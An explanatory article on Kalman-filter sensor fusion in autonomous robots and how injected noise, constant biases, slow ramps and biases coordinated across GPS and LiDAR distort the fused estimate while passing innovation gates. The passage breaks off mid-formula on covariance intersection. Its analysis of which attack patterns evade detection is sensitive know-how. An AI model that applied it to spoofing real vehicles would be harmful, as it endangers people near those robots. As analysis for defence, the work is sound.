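# How injected noise affects multi-sensor fusion in autonomous robots

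## How does a robot combine its sensors with a Gaussian filter?

Sensor fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate that is less uncertain than any one sensor could give. Self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous robots use it to estimate their position, velocity and attitude (which way they point and how far they tilt). These quantities together make up the state, x. The standard tools are the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, and its many descendants. These are all Gaussian filters, which means they represent the belief about the state by a mean, the best estimate, and a covariance P, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

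A Gaussian filter weights each sensor according to how much error the filter's designers expect from it. This weighting does not account for injected noise, which is any error that an adversary adds to a sensor's output, whether random, constant or slowly growing. This matters because Gaussian filters are so common. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the papers on fusion-based localisation at the leading robotics conferences of 2018 and 2019 and found that 14 of 18 used some form of Kalman filter. The main alternative is the factor graph, which estimates a series of past states together and is used in the mapping system *GLIO2* (2026). Factor graphs usually weight measurements by their stated uncertainty too, so much of what follows also applies to them.

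### What the sensors measure

A GPS receiver uses synchronised signals from at least four satellites to solve for three position coordinates and a correction to its own clock. It works almost anywhere under open sky, and its error does not grow with time. However, it gives no heading, and Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, uses GPS on a vehicle as a standard example of a sensor that reveals only part of the state. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) reports sub-metre accuracy for commercial receivers and centimetre accuracy for receivers with real-time corrections, but atmospheric delays and signals that bounce off buildings degrade both.

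LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of laser light. LiDAR localisation finds the robot's position by matching each scan against a stored map. Shen and colleagues note that rain, fog and an out-of-date map all spoil the match. Scenery that looks the same from many places also spoils it. *GLIO2* describes this problem with repetitive high-rise facades, and *MIL-LC* (2026), a paper on localising mobile robots, describes it in tunnels, where a scan gives little information about how far along the robot has travelled.

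An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rate of turn. It needs no map or outside signal and delivers readings very fast. However, computing position requires integrating acceleration twice, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² becomes a position error of 5 m in ten seconds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that gyroscope errors make this worse because, when the tilt estimate is wrong, the computer subtracts gravity in the wrong direction and the remainder looks like real acceleration.

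Magnetometers measure the Earth's magnetic field, which gives a heading that does not drift, but steel in a building can make them useless indoors. Cameras capture far more information than any of these sensors, but software has to extract position from the images, and this is less reliable in poor light or in front of a blank wall.

No sensor on this list is good enough by itself, but they tend to fail in different situations. *MIL-LC* gives these "complementary failure modes of individual sensors" as the reason for fusion. GPS can stop an IMU's drift, and an IMU can track the robot's motion through a tunnel where there is no GPS signal.

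### Weighting two measurements

Suppose two sensors measure the same position and return z₁ and z₂, and we want the best way to combine the two readings. Each sensor has random error with zero mean, the errors are uncorrelated, and their variances are R₁ and R₂. The measurement variance R is the uncertainty the filter attributes to a sensor.

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the answer in a few lines. If the two readings happen to agree, the combination should return the same value, so the weights must sum to one:

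$$\hat{x} = (1-w)\,z_1 + w\,z_2$$

Because the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the combination is

$$(1-w)^2 R_1 + w^2 R_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest, and substituting it back gives the fused variance P:

$$w = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}, \qquad \frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{R_1} + \frac{1}{R_2}$$

Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of its variance, or precision, so the rule is called inverse-variance weighting. The precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the sensors' precisions.

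If a robot's GPS has a variance of 4 m² (a standard deviation of 2 m) and its LiDAR localisation has a variance of 1 m², the precisions are 0.25 and 1, which sum to 1.25. GPS gets a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and LiDAR gets 0.8, and the fused variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8 m². If GPS puts the robot at 12 m along a road and LiDAR puts it at 10 m, the fused position is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4 m.

A plain average of the two readings would have a variance of 1.25 m², which is worse than the 1 m² from the LiDAR alone. The weighted combination has a lower variance than either sensor because it uses the GPS reading but gives it less weight.

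Fusion gives a modest gain in accuracy on average, but not every time. For the same 4:1 ratio of variances, *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) gives a chance of about 73% that the fused value is closer to the truth than the noisier sensor's reading. Allowing for the fact that the fused value contains that reading raises the chance to 75%. The same calculation gives only about 58% against the better sensor.

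The weights do not depend on the readings. If the two readings differed by 50 m instead of 2 m, the weights would still be 0.2 and 0.8, and the stated variance would still be 0.8 m².

### One cycle of the Kalman filter

A moving robot can use its previous position estimate as well as its sensors. From that estimate and a rough idea of how it has moved since, it can predict where it is now. The Kalman filter fuses this prediction with each new measurement by the rule just derived. Pei and colleagues show the connection by rewriting the fused value as z₁ + w(z₂ − z₁). If z₁ is the prediction and z₂ is the new measurement, then w is the gain K.

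The cycle below follows a robot on a straight road. It starts with an estimate of 100 m and a variance P of 0.8 m². A minus sign marks values that the filter computes before it uses the new measurement.

**Predict.**

$$x^- = Fx + Bu, \qquad P^- = FPF^\top + Q$$

The matrix F describes how the state evolves on its own, and Bu adds the effect of known motion u, which the IMU supplies on many robots. The process noise Q is the uncertainty that the movement adds. Suppose the robot has driven 5 m and Q is 0.2 m². The predicted position is 105 m and its variance rises to 1 m². Every prediction in this example increases the variance, so a robot cannot rely on prediction alone for long. *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot, states that the errors in velocity and position become too large after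 only a few seconds.

**Innovation.**

$$\nu = z - Hx^-, \qquad S = HP^-H^\top + R$$

The innovation ν is the difference between the sensor's reading and the reading the filter predicted. The matrix H picks out the part of the state the sensor measures. S is the variance the innovation should have if everything is working, and it combines the prediction's uncertainty with the sensor's. If GPS now returns 107 m, the innovation is 2 m and S is 1 + 4 = 5 m².

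**Gain.**

$$K = P^-H^\top S^{-1}$$

The gain is the share of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate. Here it is 1/5 = 0.2. The prediction has the same variance as the LiDAR in the earlier example, so GPS gets the same weight as before. The gain would be smaller with a noisier sensor and larger with a less certain prediction.

**Update.**

$$x = x^- + K\nu$$

The new estimate is 105 + 0.2 × 2 = 105.4 m.

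**Covariance update.**

$$P = (I - KH)P^-$$

The measurement adds information, so the variance falls from 1 m² to 0.8 m², its starting value. With GPS alone, the variance would return to 0.8 m² after every reading, because each movement adds 0.2 m² and each GPS reading removes the same amount.

If a LiDAR reading also arrives, the filter repeats the last four steps with R = 1 m². The gain is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and P falls to about 0.44 m². The order of the readings makes no difference. Pei and colleagues show that fusing estimates one at a time loses nothing compared with fusing them all together.

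The measurement z appears in the update of the estimate but not in the update of P, so the uncertainty represented by P shrinks by the same amount whether the reading is accurate or false.

The other feature is that, when the state has several parts, the filter can correct quantities that the sensor did not measure. P records how errors in one part correlate with errors in another, and the gain uses these correlations to make the corrections. In ArduPilot's filter, a GPS position reading corrects the estimates of velocity, angles and gyroscope bias as well as position. This is a strength of the method, but it also means that a false position reading introduces errors into the other estimates.

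### The extended and error-state forms

The equations above require motion and measurement to be linear, but a turning robot's motion is not. The extended Kalman filter uses the nonlinear functions to predict the state and the reading, then replaces them with linear approximations to compute P and K. It calculates these approximations at the current estimate, so a false reading that shifts the estimate can also distort the gain in later steps, which cannot happen in the linear filter. The unscented Kalman filter instead passes a small set of chosen points through the nonlinear functions.

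The error-state form splits the state into a nominal state, which follows the robot's motion, and a small error, which is all the filter estimates. After each measurement, the computer adds the estimated error to the nominal state and resets the error to zero (*Derivations of Error-State Kalman Filter Kinematics*, 2026). According to *Notes on Kalman Filter (KF, EKF, ESKF, IEKF, IESKF)* (2024), the advantage is that the error stays close to zero, where straight-line approximations are good. Innovation, gain and measurement variance have the same roles in all these versions.

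### The gate

Sensors sometimes return wild values, and a filter that used them all would lurch. Most practical filters therefore test each measurement before using it. They compute the normalised innovation squared, which in one dimension is

$$d^2 = \frac{\nu^2}{S}$$

and for several dimensions is $\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$. This is the squared surprise relative to the surprise one should expect. When the filter's model holds and the errors are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has dimensions. The gate is a threshold on d². The filter rejects a measurement above it or gives it less weight.

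For a one-dimensional measurement, the common threshold is 3.841, which uncorrupted readings exceed 5% of the time (the false alarm rate). In the running example, the GPS innovation of 2 m gives d² = 4/5 = 0.8, well below the threshold. The filter would reject a GPS reading only if it differed from the prediction by more than √(3.841 × 5), or about 4.4 m. For a LiDAR reading tested against the same prediction, S is 2 m² and the limit is about 2.8 m. Since S includes the prediction's uncertainty, the limit in metres widens as that uncertainty grows.

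At ten readings a second, a filter with a 5% false alarm rate would discard a good reading every two seconds on average. Many systems use looser gates. *FusionCore* (2026), an open-source filter for robots, sets its default thresholds at 10.83 for heading and 16.27 for a three-dimensional GPS position, and good readings exceed either only once in a thousand. In the running example, a threshold of 10.83 would accept GPS readings that differ from the prediction by up to about 7.4 m. ArduPilot's documentation expresses its gates in standard deviations and notes that a tighter gate rejects more good measurements, while a looser one accepts more bad ones.

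The gate works very well against gross errors. *FusionCore* reports that a 500 m jump in GPS position produced a d² of 60,505 and left the estimate unchanged. But if an error is small enough to pass the gate, the filter gives the reading its normal weight.

### The assumptions an adversary can break

The four assumptions about measurement errors in the derivation above do not include Gaussian noise, although textbooks often suggest that it is required. Pei and colleagues point out that inverse-variance weighting needs only means and variances. The Gaussian shape matters for the gate because the gate's false alarm rate is calculated from the chi-squared distribution.

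The standard filter assumes that prediction and measurement errors have zero mean. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not a constant offset, and the filter doesn't account for an offset unless its designers add it to the state as a quantity to estimate. Ordinary sensors can violate this assumption even without an attack. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a sonar that overestimates distance when its pulse reflects off certain materials, and according to *Do we always need a filter?*, prediction and measurement are rarely both free of bias. An adversary can add an offset deliberately and choose its size.

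The filter must also have the right variance. R is usually chosen in advance. ArduPilot's documentation suggests estimating it from a flight log. For example, if the innovations in GPS position stay within about 0.5 m, then 0.5 m is a good starting value for the noise setting. This is sensible if the sensor will keep behaving as it did during the test flight. R can be wrong even without an attack. *GLIO2* criticises systems that reduce each LiDAR scan to a fixed position and covariance before fusion, because the result can be overconfident. If an adversary makes a sensor noisier without changing its stated R, the filter gives that sensor too much weight.

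The precisions add only if the sensors' errors are independent. With weights of 0.2 for GPS and 0.8 for LiDAR, a correlation ρ between their errors changes the true fused variance from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.64ρ m². At a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1.12 m², which is worse than using LiDAR alone, but the filter still calculates 0.8 m². GPS and LiDAR work on such different principles that their natural errors should be largely uncorrelated, but someone who can interfere with both sensors can correlate their errors.

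Finally, the errors must be independent over time. If a single GPS reading has a standard deviation of 2 m, the average of a hundred independent readings of a stationary robot has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If all hundred share the same error, the average is no better than a single reading, but the filter's P shrinks just as fast. Even without an adversary, signals that bounce off a nearby building produce errors that last for many readings. This is probably the easiest of the four assumptions for an adversary to violate, since it only requires repeating the same error.

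### Faults and adversaries

Ordinary faults violate all four assumptions, so a filter that has worked for years must tolerate some violation, but it may still fail under an attack. A loose connector or a reflected satellite signal produces errors without regard to the state of the filter, and engineers can collect logs, count how often such errors occur and set R and the gate to match. An adversary chooses the size, direction and timing of the error, and may choose them with the gate in mind. Logs of past faults are therefore little help in predicting how often attacks will occur or what the errors will look like.

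The same difference matters for redundancy. ArduPilot's documentation says that fusing all available measurements makes a vehicle less susceptible to faults in a single sensor, which is a fair claim about faults. In *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor vulnerabilities, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that cross-checking between sensors protects a system only if some of the sensors remain uncompromised. They add that attacking several sensors together is difficult, even when the sensors are of the same kind. But interference that travels along a shared power supply, for example, can reach every redundant sensor at once. More broadly, Shen and colleagues point out that designers built fusion algorithms mainly for accuracy and robustness, not security.

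Noise can enter a sensor by several physical routes. Radio is the best-known route for GPS, because civilian satellite signals aren't authenticated and a receiver can lock on to counterfeit ones. Sound and ultrasound can shake the tiny mechanical parts inside gyroscopes and accelerometers, which then register false motion. Light can blind a camera or LiDAR, or create false returns. Electromagnetic interference can reach a sensor's wiring through the air or travel along its power cables. Xiao and colleagues distinguish interference that drowns the measurement in noise from spoofing, which produces false readings that look legitimate. They also caution that many attacks have worked only in the laboratory, and that electromagnetic ones in particular are often limited to short range. Whatever the route, the filter receives only a number z, which it combines with the R its designers assigned to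 that sensor.

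## What happens to the fused estimate when noise is injected into one sensor?

An error injected into one sensor moves the fused estimate in proportion to that sensor's weight. In the running example, the weights are 0.2 for GPS and 0.8 for LiDAR. If an adversary adds an error b to the GPS reading, the fused position becomes

$$0.2\,(z_{\text{GPS}} + b) + 0.8\,z_{\text{LiDAR}}$$

which is the uncorrupted position plus 0.2b. An error of 10 m on GPS therefore moves the fused position by 2 m, while the same error on LiDAR moves it by 8 m. Weighting sensors by their precision makes the most trusted sensor the most damaging one to corrupt.

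The reported variance stays at 0.8 m² in both cases, a standard deviation of about 0.9 m. A planner that relied on this figure would assume that about one estimate in forty is off by 2 m or more, and that an error of 8 m is practically impossible.

These figures don't account for the gate, which would usually reject a sudden 10 m error. The 5% gate from the previous section accepts GPS innovations up to about 4.4 m and LiDAR innovations up to about 2.8 m. With gains of 0.2 and 0.5, a single GPS reading can move the estimate by up to about 0.9 m and a single LiDAR reading by up to about 1.4 m, so LiDAR can do more harm even though it is more accurate and has a stricter gate.

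### Why the reported covariance does not react

Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar (2018), in *Strategies to Inject Spoofed Measurement Data to Mislead Kalman Filter*, point out that the error covariance P and the gain K are predictable before any reading arrives, because neither depends on the measurements. If two copies of a linear filter start from the same P and one of them receives corrupted readings, their estimates drift apart, but both have the same P at every step.

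This result is exact only for a linear filter that uses every reading. When a gate rejects a reading, the filter skips the update and P keeps growing, so P depends partly on the data. In an extended Kalman filter, a false reading can also change P through the linear approximations. But P does not necessarily rise when the estimate gets worse. Nonlinear filters can be overconfident even without an attack, and *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) traces this to inaccurate approximations of the covariances in the update step.

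An R that is too small has the same effect and is common in practice. *FusionCore* used recordings from a wheeled robot on a university campus, where the standard deviation in the GPS messages is 3 m. If the horizontal errors had that spread, 95% of them would be below about 7.3 m. Although nobody was interfering with the receiver, the actual 95th percentile was 9.7 m in a recording from June 2012 and 53.1 m in one from that November.

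### How errors build up over time

A moving robot's filter carries its past errors forward, so the effect of an attack depends on how the injected errors follow one another. Let b_k be the error injected into reading k, and let e_k be the resulting difference between the corrupted estimate and the estimate the filter would otherwise have produced. Subtracting the equations of the two filters cancels the robot's motion and the sensor's own noise, leaving

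$$e_k = (I-KH)F\,e_{k-1} + K b_k$$

The gain multiplies the new error, and the first term is what remains of earlier errors. Lu and Niu (2017), in *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation*, write the same relation as a sum over all past injections.

The simplest case is a filter with one position sensor and a random-walk model, in which the robot's position changes by a small random amount between readings. Here F and H are both 1. With R = 4 m² and Q = 0.2 m², the variance settles into the cycle from the previous section, with a steady gain of 0.2. According to *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025), the steady gain of such a filter depends only on the ratio of Q to R, which is 0.05 here. The error then follows

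$$e_k = 0.8\,e_{k-1} + 0.2\,b_k$$

If the filter accepts a single injected error of 10 m, the estimate shifts by 2 m. The shift falls to 1.6 m at the next reading and to about 0.2 m after ten more. An adversary has to keep injecting errors to have a lasting effect.

When a slowly varying error is injected into GPS, each update contributes the gain times the injected error to the fused estimate. These contributions add up while the error persists, and the total depends on the shape of the injected noise. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes the result as a persistent bias equal to the gain times the injected error, but that product is the contribution of only one update.

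### White noise

White noise consists of errors that are independent from one reading to the next and average zero. If its variance is σ², the variance V of the resulting error in the estimate settles where each update leaves it unchanged:

$$V = 0.8^2\,V + 0.2^2\,\sigma^2, \qquad V = \frac{0.04}{0.36}\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.11\,\sigma^2$$

For a steady gain K, the fraction of the injected variance that reaches the estimate is K/(2 − K). At K = 0.2, this is about 11% of the variance, so the standard deviation of the noise reaching the estimate is a third of that injected. A steady one-sensor filter computes a running average in which the weight of each reading shrinks by a fixed factor as it ages. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives the same formula for this average, which is also used in factory quality control.

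White noise is therefore an inefficient way to corrupt the estimate, and it is also easy to detect. To add 4 m² to the estimate's mean squared error, the injected noise must have a variance of 36 m². This raises the variance of the innovations from 5 m² to 45 m², and about half of them would exceed the threshold of 3.841.

### A constant bias

If every reading contains the same error b, the recursion gives

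$$e_k = b\,(1 - 0.8^k)$$

which approaches b. The filter absorbs the whole bias, even though its gain is only 0.2. The gain applies to the difference between the reading and the prediction, and the prediction already contains the error from earlier readings. Each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap until none is left.

The estimate absorbs the bias quickly. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), a statistics paper, proves that a steady Kalman filter is equivalent to exponential smoothing and gives the time constant as −Δt/ln(1 − K), where K is the gain and Δt is the time between readings. With a gain of 0.2, the estimate absorbs 63% of the bias in about 4.5 readings. If the bias is 2 m, the estimate is wrong by 0.4 m after one reading and by about 1.8 m after ten.

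The innovation shrinks as the error in the estimate grows. The bias adds 2 m to the first innovation, well within the gate's limit of 4.4 m, but only about 0.3 m to the tenth. By the time the estimate is off by almost the full 2 m, the innovations look normal again. The bias eventually adds 4 m² to the mean squared error, as much as white noise with a standard deviation of 6 m.

### A ramp

A ramp is an error that grows steadily, here by 0.1 m per reading. Once the filter has settled, its estimate must also shift by 0.1 m per reading to keep up. Each shift is 0.2 times the innovation, so the innovation must contain a constant offset of

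$$\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.5 \text{ m}$$

After each update, the estimate is 0.4 m behind the false reading. When the injected error reaches 10 m, the estimate is wrong by 9.6 m.

The offset in the innovation depends on the slope of the ramp, not on the total error the ramp has reached. With a normal standard deviation of about 2.2 m, an offset of 0.5 m raises the proportion of readings above the 5% threshold only from 5% to about 5.6%. A sudden error of 10 m would almost certainly fail the test.

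More elaborate motion models don't necessarily help. Gammelli and colleagues introduce the Kalman filter with a robot in a corridor that measures only its position but also estimates its velocity. Such a filter can follow a steady ramp added to the position measurements with no lasting offset in the innovation. The false drift becomes part of the velocity estimate, which is then wrong by the slope of the ramp.

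### Extra mean squared error

Lu and Niu extend the white-noise result to filters with several sensors and a state with several parts. They call the additional error that an injection causes the extra mean squared error, A. For a filter with a steady gain, after n further readings it is

$$A_n = \sum_{m=0}^{n} D_m\,\Sigma_b\,D_m^\top, \qquad D_m = \big[(I-KH)F\big]^m K$$

where Σ_b is the covariance of the injected errors, and D_m is the share of an error that remains in the estimate m readings later. Because the injected errors average zero and are independent of the filter's ordinary errors, the two simply add. The true mean squared error is P + A, but the filter reports P.

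In the one-sensor example, D_m is 0.2 × 0.8^m. The squares of these shares sum to 1/9, which is the 11% found above.

Lu and Niu call the injected errors "random biases", but the formula assumes that the errors are independent over time, so it describes white noise. With a constant bias, the shares are added before they are squared, and they sum to 1. A constant bias therefore causes nine times as much extra mean squared error in this filter as white noise with the same mean square, and the formula would understate the error by that factor.

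Suppose an adversary can divide a fixed total variance among sensors that measure the same position, and the errors on different sensors are independent. Lu and Niu prove that the fused estimate's mean squared error increases most when all the injected variance goes to the sensor with the smallest measurement variance. Their earlier paper, *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (2015), states the same result. The sensor with the smallest variance has the largest weight, and fusion multiplies injected variance by the square of the weight. In the running example the squares are 0.04 for GPS and 0.64 for LiDAR, so the same injected variance adds sixteen times as much mean squared error through LiDAR, although LiDAR's measurement variance is only four times smaller. The most damaging division changes if the adversary can make the errors on several sensors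 agree.

Lu and Niu simulated a target moving along a line, tracked by two position sensors with variances of 3 and 4. They injected noise with a total variance of 3,000 and divided the squared error of the estimate by the covariance the filter reported. This ratio was largest when all the noise went into the better sensor. The combined reading gives that sensor a weight of 4/7 and the other 3/7, so its variance rises by about 980 if all the noise goes into the better sensor and by about 550 if it all goes into the other.

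The simulation agrees with the algebra but is weak evidence about real systems. The injected variance is about a thousand times the sensors' own, and the filter has no gate. A gate would have rejected most of these readings. The theorem also assumes that every sensor is equally easy to corrupt. On a real vehicle, an attacker may be able to interfere with the GPS receiver from a distance but have no practical way to interfere with LiDAR localisation.

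### What an honest second sensor changes

If a filter has only one position sensor, a constant bias in that sensor eventually shifts the estimate by the full bias, because the filter has no other information about position. Suppose instead that the robot has GPS and LiDAR, both report at every step, and only GPS has a constant bias b. The filter responds as if it had received one combined reading, 0.2 z_GPS + 0.8 z_LiDAR, with a variance of 0.8 m². This combined reading has a bias of 0.2b, so the error in the estimate settles at 0.2b.

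If the second sensor is unbiased, the lasting error is therefore the first sensor's bias multiplied by its share of the weight. A constant 10 m bias produces a lasting error of 2 m if it is on GPS and 8 m if it is on LiDAR, as in the single fusion at the start of this section. The process noise Q affects how quickly the filter reaches these errors but not their size. With Q = 0.2 m², the gain for the combined reading is about 0.39, so adding the second sensor shortens the time constant from 4.5 readings to two, and the filter reaches its smaller final error sooner.

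The second sensor has to measure position directly. An IMU measures how the robot moves, and its readings are the same whether the robot's estimated position is correct or 10 m to one side. If a robot combines GPS with an IMU alone, its position estimate will still eventually shift by the full amount of a constant GPS bias.

With a second sensor, a bias also leaves a lasting offset in the innovations. With a 10 m bias on GPS, the prediction error settles at 2 m, so the GPS innovations are offset by 8 m and the LiDAR innovations by 2 m in the opposite direction. With the same bias on LiDAR, the prediction error is 8 m, and the offsets are 2 m for LiDAR and 8 m for GPS. GPS has the larger innovation in both cases, even though it is unbiased in the second. The size of an innovation therefore shows that the two sensors disagree, but not which of them is wrong. If a gate then rejects the unbiased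 GPS readings, GPS no longer limits the error and the filter absorbs the full LiDAR bias.

### False detections in a flight experiment

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, tested some of these effects on real robots, using two small quadrotors that had to fly in formation 0.9 m apart. Each quadrotor used a neural network to draw a box around a ground robot in its camera image, then calculated its own position relative to that robot. The calculation used the ground robot's known width, so a box that was too wide made the robot appear too close. A Kalman filter fused these positions with velocity data from a motion capture system, which stood in for the quadrotors' own visual-inertial odometry.

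The experiment consisted of 16 flights of 1,000 filter cycles each, with interference on only one quadrotor. The researchers imitated the effects of manipulated images by altering the detections by hand rather than the images themselves. They either withheld detections, as if the network had mistaken the ground robot for something else, or added ten displaced boxes around the true one. The false boxes had a confidence 10% higher than the true one, and because the filter calculated R from the network's confidence in each detection, it gave the false positions a smaller R than the true position. A gate discarded positions too far from the prediction, and the filter used the closest one that remained.

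The table gives results for eight of the flights. The formation error is the root mean square difference between the estimated and commanded offset of the two quadrotors. The size of P is its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the most uncertain direction.

| Interference | Formation error (m) | Peak size of P | Size of P summed over the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.09 | 41.5 |
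| Detections withheld, 20% | 0.08 | 1.05 | 56.9 |
| Detections withheld, 80% | 0.10 | 1.40 | 231.8 |
| Detections withheld, 95% | 0.62 | 11.88 | 1,985.1 |
| False boxes, displaced by 15% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 40.4 |
| False boxes, displaced by 30% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 44.3 |
| False boxes, displaced by 45% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 46.1 |
| False boxes, displaced by 75% | 0.21 | 0.74 | 45.7 |

Missing data and false data had very different effects on the filter's reported uncertainty. Withholding 80% of the detections raised the summed P, which measures that uncertainty, more than fivefold, as it should when the filter has less information. The formation error rose only from 0.06 m to 0.10 m. When the same share of detections was missing in longer unbroken stretches, the summed P reached 586 and the error reached 0.12 m.

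False boxes displaced by 45% raised the formation error to 0.25 m, about four times its normal value, but raised the summed P by only 11%. With a displacement of 15%, the error doubled and the summed P was slightly lower than in the flight without interference. The linear theory predicts this false confidence. The agreement is not perfect, since the peak of P rose in the flights with larger displacements. This probably happened because the gate sometimes rejected every available position, which left the filter without an update. Rejection may also explain why a displacement of 75% did less harm than one of 45%, but with only one flight for each setting, the difference could be chance.

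The formation error is an imperfect measure of estimation error because it compares the estimate with the commanded offset, not the quadrotors' true positions, and so includes flight control errors. Processing the additional boxes also raised the average cycle time from 35 ms to 41 ms in the flight with a displacement of 30%. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani traced the large position error in that flight to the step that chooses among the detections, which failed about 11 seconds after the start. Comparing P with the formation error is more informative than looking at the absolute errors, since P would have been much larger if the filter had treated the false data as uncertainty.

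## What changes when the noise is coordinated across several sensors?

In coordinated noise, an adversary injects errors into several sensors and chooses them to agree with one another. Fusion reduces independent errors because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the weighted average, but errors that agree do not cancel. Coordinated noise also corrupts the second sensor, which in the previous section was accurate and limited the lasting error from a GPS bias to one fifth of the bias.

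### Independent errors shrink, shared errors do not

Suppose a robot averages N sensors with equal weights of 1/N, and an adversary adds an error of variance s² to each. If the errors are independent, each sensor contributes s²/N² and the total is s²/N. If every sensor receives the same error, the average contains that error in full and the variance stays at s². For a correlation ρ between each pair of errors, the added variance is

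$$\frac{s^2}{N}\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

With a correlation of 0.2, ten sensors reduce the injected variance to 0.28 s², and a hundred reduce it only to about 0.21 s². Adding more sensors cannot reduce it below 0.2 s².

In the running example, independent errors of variance s² on GPS and LiDAR add

$$0.2^2 s^2 + 0.8^2 s^2 = 0.68\,s^2$$

to the variance of the fused position, and a common error adds (0.2 + 0.8)² s² = 1.0 s². The difference is modest because LiDAR dominates the estimate, so there was little averaging to lose. Coordination matters most when a robot has many sensors of similar quality, which is also when fusion improves accuracy most.

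Coordination also changes the best way to use a limited noise budget. Lu and Niu's advice to put all the noise into the most precise sensor holds only for independent errors. With four equally good sensors, putting all the noise into one raises the fused variance by a sixteenth of the total injected variance. Splitting the total equally and making the four errors identical raises it by a quarter of the total, four times as much. In the running example, the best coordinated split increases the added variance only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68 of the total.

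### Why comparing the sensors does not help

Let the adversary add the same constant bias b to both readings. Their difference is

$$(z_{\text{GPS}}+b)-(z_{\text{LiDAR}}+b) = z_{\text{GPS}}-z_{\text{LiDAR}}$$

and b has disappeared. Any check based on this difference has the same alarm rate with the bias as without it. The table compares a shared bias of 10 m with the two single-sensor cases from the previous section, after a filter without a gate has settled.

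| 10 m bias on | Error in the estimate | Offset in GPS innovation | Offset in LiDAR innovation | Offset in GPS minus LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS only | 2 m | 8 m | −2 m | 10 m |
| LiDAR only | 8 m | −8 m | 2 m | −10 m |
| Both | 10 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The shared bias causes the largest error but no lasting change in the innovations. It also shifts the estimate quickly, because the two sensors have a combined gain of about 0.39. If the filter accepts the readings, the estimate shifts by about nine tenths of the shared bias in five readings, compared with ten for the filter with GPS alone.

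The two false values do not have to match exactly. Honest GPS and LiDAR readings differ by a random amount with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 m², so a test on the difference with a 5% false-alarm rate has a limit of about 4.4 m. A 10 m bias on one sensor would exceed that limit more than 99% of the time. If the adversary biases both sensors but the biases differ by 1 m, the alarm rate rises only from 5% to about 7%. Averaging a hundred differences would expose the 1 m mismatch, provided the sensors' ordinary errors are independent over time, but it would not reveal the bias that the sensors share. More accurate sensors leave less room for a mismatch. If both had a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 1 m mismatch would be about seven standard deviations of the difference.

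A joint test of both innovations can even favour false readings that agree. The innovations are correlated because both contain the prediction error, and a correct test accounts for this. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), a mathematical text on combining sensors, gives an example with two residuals of 0.20 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. The normalised squared residual is 2 if the errors are uncorrelated, but about 1.05 if their correlation is 0.9, because matching residuals are less surprising when the errors tend to move together.

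The running example behaves in the same way. With a prediction variance of 1 m², the joint innovation covariance is

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose both innovations are +2.7 m. Each passes its own 5% gate, and the joint value of d² is 4.05, below the threshold of 5.99 for two measurements. The filter accepts the pair and moves the estimate by 1.5 m. If one innovation is +2.7 m and the other is −2.7 m, each still passes alone, but the joint value is 7.29 and the pair fails. This behaviour is correct when the sensors have no injected noise, since a prediction 2.7 m too low would produce exactly the agreeing pair, but coordinated noise produces the same pair.

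A robot at position x whose sensors both have a bias of b receives the same readings as a robot at x + b with unbiased sensors, so no test that uses only those readings can distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires another source of information, such as another position sensor or a measurement of the robot's motion.

### What motion sensors can contradict

A bias that appears suddenly on both sensors looks like a jump in position, which conflicts with an IMU that recorded no such movement. In a filter that uses the IMU for its predictions, the conflict appears in both innovations, and a jump of 10 m would fail both gates. However, rejecting both sensors leaves the filter with only the prediction, so the gates widen as P grows. If the process noise Q is 0.2 m² per reading, the gates reach 10 m after a little over a hundred readings, and a bias that is still present can then enter the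 estimate.

A slow ramp conflicts less with the IMU data. If both false positions drift by 0.1 m per reading, each innovation is offset by a constant of only about 0.26 m, however far the positions have drifted. If only one sensor drifts, the difference between its readings and those of the unaffected sensor grows until a check detects it.

At ten readings a second, this drift amounts to a false speed of 1 m/s. An accelerometer responds only to changes in speed, so it can contradict the start of the drift but not its continuation. If the false speed builds up over ten seconds, the missing acceleration is 0.1 m/s². This is the same size as the constant accelerometer error in the first section's example, and a filter that estimates such errors may attribute the discrepancy to the IMU. Wheel encoders, which count wheel turns, are more useful here because they measure speed directly and contradict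 the drift for as long as it lasts.

### Covariance intersection

Correlated errors also occur without an adversary, and robotics has a standard method for dealing with them. Two robots that exchange position estimates may both have used the same map or the same earlier measurement. If a filter treats their estimates as independent, it counts the shared information twice and reports too small a variance. Gammelli and colleagues recommend covariance intersection when the correlation is unknown. Given estimates x_A and x_B with covariances P_A and P_B, it computes

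$$P_{CI}^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}$$

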